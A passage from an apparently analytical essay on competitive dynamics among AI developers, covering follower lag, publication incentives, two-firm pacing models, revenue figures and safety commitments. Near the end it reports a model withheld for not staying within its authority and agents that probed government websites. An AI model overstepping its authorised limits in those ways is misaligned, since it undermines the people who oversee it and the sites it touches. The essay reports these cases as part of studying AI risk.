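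A follower may also copy a capability without copying the safeguards. This is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after finding a fault. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

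Such followers add another system that could cause harm, and they also weaken the leader's reason for caution. If a rival will release the same capability without safeguards six months later, the leader's restraint delays the danger by only six months. The delay may still be valuable if others can use it to repair software or prepare defences.

### What happens if developers publish everything

The shortest possible lag is zero. Gan considers a limiting case in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. This changes a developer's incentives in two ways:

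1. A discovery brings every developer's arrival date forward by the same amount. It doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, so the contest no longer rewards speed.
2. With N developers, each one's research supplies one Nth of the shared progress. It saves everyone one Nth as much time as the same increase by all of them would, and adds one Nth as much danger. Each developer therefore weighs the time saved against the danger in the same proportion as a common rule would.

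Under full publication, developers therefore get no reward for arriving first, and each one takes into account all of the danger it adds. On average, they do as little capability research as they would if they had agreed on a common pace.

Real releases fall short of this. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. At Gan's baseline decisiveness, a four-month head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 1.35, which raises its chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 40 percent. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

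An open-weight release also reveals much less than full publication, because it gives rivals a finished model but not necessarily the experiments behind it or the developer's next idea. Most sharing currently goes from followers to leaders, since open-weight models are usually behind the leading closed ones. Gan adds that openness has to be enforced. The danger in the theoretical model is loss of control over AI, so its result is of little use for judging the harm that people could do deliberately with published findings.

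### When two firms can hold a slower pace

Developers might also slow down without publishing anything if each expects the others to respond to its actions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when two profit-seeking firms could do this without government intervention.

The firms' speeds range from 0 to 1, and safety improves at a fixed speed, g, whatever they do. A hazard begins only when the more capable system exceeds the level that safety can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

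The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, above the safe level. If both firms advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard may end them at any time. Both firms prefer racing together when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this threshold, a shared slower pace cannot last. A second threshold applies when a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing down, the firm gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, while its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. It still races if

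λ < (1 − g)α

Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the second threshold, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. The table gives the thresholds for α = 2 and g = 0.5.

| Harm from a rival's progress (β) | Only racing is stable below | Perpetual racing is not stable above |
|---|---|---|
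| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 1 |

In the bottom row, progress mainly moves customers from one firm to the other. The firms gain little by racing together, so even a small hazard can be enough to keep them at a slower pace. In the top row, progress mostly enlarges the market, so holding back is worthwhile only if the hazard is much greater. If the firms can observe and respond to each other, then, fierce rivalry does not always make restraint harder.

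Faster safety progress helps too. With β at 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the thresholds from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, firms that could previously only race would then be able to keep a safe pace. They would use all of the extra safety progress to develop faster, so in one sense the offset fraction would be 1, but their systems would stay within the safe level.

Slowing down requires the leader to let its rival catch up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down after drawing level, both firms do better than they would by racing. A developer that thinks a small lead could become permanent would give up much more than 1.5 percent.

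Secrecy makes restraint harder. Firms may use a new model internally before they release it, so rivals learn about their progress after a lag. With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula implies that firms can sustain a shared pace only if this lag is at most about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, or about 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9. Firms in a less dangerous race therefore have to see each other's progress sooner. One unit is the time a firm needs at full speed to raise its capability by 1, so these figures do not convert into months. The paper suggests that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

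The model has only two firms, and slowing down does not free any resources for safety work. It identifies which outcomes could last, but not which one real companies would choose.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with the median lead lasting about seven weeks.

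These figures count models, so a new leading model does not always mean a new leading company. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the top score from OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro. Some leads are also too small to measure reliably. In the table Epoch AI published with this finding, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but each has an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in a table from May 2026 and lower in the later one, although neither model had changed.

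Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight and Chinese models are behind the frontier.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, estimate from October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models in cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models in understanding furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
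| Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but that the best closed model had moved further ahead by then.

The four-month figure may be too low. In the same finding, Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on the index. It also reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. Followers may also do better on well-known public tests than on unfamiliar work. With a premium of 100 a year, a lead of four to seven months is worth 33 to 57.

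These lags do not measure how long the leader's premium lasts. Closed rivals may match the leader within weeks, long before an open-weight model does, and customers may stay with a supplier after others have caught up. The tests also cover mostly released models, so they would miss a lead that a company kept for internal use.

### Revenue, prices and customers

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that US companies publish before offering shares to the public. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), up from $1.16 billion in the same period of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of financial instruments and involved no cash.

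Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion and operating income of $974 million, an operating margin of about 8 percent. That quarter was the first profitable one of the six shown.

Figures for OpenAI are less certain. Its finance chief said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in September 2026 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Annualised figures scale up a short period's sales to a full year, so they are well above a fast-growing company's reported revenue. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, for example,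 corresponds to about $46 billion a year.

If these reports are roughly right, two companies have similar revenue, so neither has taken the whole market. Anthropic grew fourteenfold in a year without a lasting lead on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that most sales do not depend on having the highest overall score. Customers might instead choose the best model for a particular task, such as programming, and each of those smaller markets could still be close to winner-take-all. As in the earlier examples, the revenue split alone is weak evidence about the prize share.

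Prices have fallen quickly. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. o1 had come out only the month before. Epoch AI sees falling prices as a sign of both stronger competition and greater efficiency. Stronger competition reduces the leader's premium, but greater efficiency may not, because a company whose costs fall as fast as its prices can keep the same profit margin.

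*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many business customers depend on one supplier because they have built their software, data and tools around its model. But it also describes routing software that sends requests to whichever model the customer chooses, which may make switching easier over time. The paper offers these points as reasons for its modelling choices and does not measure how often customers switch.

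Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in its filing, which means that existing customers as a group spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, even counting those who left or spent less. Few large customers can have left, but many may have also bought from OpenAI and Google. In a market growing this fast, high retention is weak evidence that customers are locked in.

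Followers can also learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the research needed to produce answers like them. Epoch AI considered distillation and hiring as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete in an April 2026 newsletter. The measured lags do not separate the effect of distillation from that of followers' own research, so we cannot use them to estimate how much further behind followers would be without distillation. If followers depend heavily on copying, a leader could lengthen its lead by restricting access to its best model, but it would also lose sales.

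Large spending commitments may increase the pressure to win. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes Anthropic's business as thriving but cites $441 billion in commitments as a caveat. Kahawatungu puts the total for the named computing contracts at about $637 billion. Suppose two developers would receive 75 for winning and 25 for losing, and each must pay 20 win or lose, unless a disaster ends the business. The winner is left with 55 and the loser with 5. The difference is still 50, but it is now a much larger part of what they have to lose. The prize share rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the risk in the two-developer example rises from 22 to 34 percent.

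### Could a small lead become permanent?

A market in which rivals catch up within months might still become winner-take-all. If AI systems take over AI research, a leader could use its better system to improve the next one faster than its rivals can. With the same premium of 100 a year, even a 3.4 percent chance that a four-month lead becomes permanent doubles the lead's expected value, from 33 to 66, and a 10 percent chance raises it to about 130.

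Gan's baseline shows how the gap in capability could widen. AI does more of the research as the race goes on, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. If a rival follows the same path four months behind, the leader's advantage grows from 6 percent of the scale when the rival starts to 59 percent when the leader finishes.

However, the rival is never more than four months behind, and it catches up when it reaches the top of the scale. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those four months to do something its rivals could not undo, or find a way to lengthen the lag. It might take control of scarce computing power or persuade a government to restrict competitors, and a state might gain a military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence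 could be militarily decisive, but that is much longer than the lags measured so far.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives another reason to expect one winner. A popular model collects data from its users, and the data improve the model, which attracts more users. The paper compares how strongly new data improve a model with how quickly old data lose their value. Above a critical ratio of the first to the second, the market tends towards a single supplier. The paper argues that training on human feedback and on AI-generated data pushes the industry past this threshold.

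The record since 2024 does not fit this prediction well. Developers have relied heavily on both kinds of data, yet capability leads have shortened. The effect could still appear later, or in revenue before it appears in test scores.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues instead that large training runs have not given anyone a durable advantage, and that DeepSeek showed training costs to be a weaker barrier than many had assumed. It concludes that models have become a commodity, so no developer can win the whole market for them. Governments also have a reason to keep several suppliers, because having only one capable supplier leaves them little bargaining power. If they do this consistently, part of the reward no longer depends on coming first.

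Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a pure commodity market, where customers would have moved to the cheapest adequate model. Its 8 percent operating margin is less clear evidence, because a company that spends heavily on the next model can have a small margin even if it charges a large premium. More importantly, evidence from the market so far cannot refute a claim about what will happen once AI does most of the research. Followers would also have AI systems doing research, a few months behind the leader's. The dispute is largely about whether progress would then depend more on having the best model or on things rivals can also obtain, such as chips and published ideas.

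Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company takes the acceleration seriously. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, the company warns that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety work. But companies list many unlikely dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this warning is about safety, not a permanent lead.

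Investors' valuations are also consistent with either a shared prize or a winner-take-all one. The same article reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. An investor might pay that much for a secure share of a large market, or for a modest chance of owning nearly all of a much larger one.

### What developers' conduct reveals

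Companies' safety commitments give some idea of what they think they would lose by holding back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to use as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

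This fits the contest models, in which a developer far ahead of its rivals gives up little by being careful. It does not show how large Anthropic thinks the prize is, because a company might refuse to pause in a close race for several reasons. Second place might earn too little, the company might expect rivals to create the same danger anyway, or it might believe that it would handle the technology more safely than they would. That last belief can make a developer hurry even when the winnings are split equally.

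Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards depends on what a rival has released, not on who is ahead. It resembles the rule under which the least safe system decides. A developer with nothing to gain from a release would have no reason to relax its safeguards, so the clause implies that OpenAI thinks it could lose something by keeping them. The loss could be a few months' sales or permanent leadership of the market. If open-weight followers keep releasing similar capabilities with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may often have reason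 to consider using the clause.

Several companies also held models back in 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

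These delays are evidence against the idea that developers will accept any risk to stay in front, but they are still compatible with a strong race. By Gan's illustrative figures, arriving a month later reduces a developer's expected reward by about 2.5 percent, so it would wait if the month prevented a larger expected loss. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had started to release in September. A faulty product can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a company may delay it even if it gives no weight to the risk of a wider disaster.

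A delayed release does not necessarily slow development, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. The company may also extend its lead without its rivals seeing it. A company gives up more by pausing training, so a pause is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). The pause followed a specific failure and growing public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

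In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. A company that would gain from a rule binding everyone may call for one while it keeps racing. Critics cited in the paper warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies. A leading company might make the same public appeal whether it wanted to keep newcomers out or feared a disaster.
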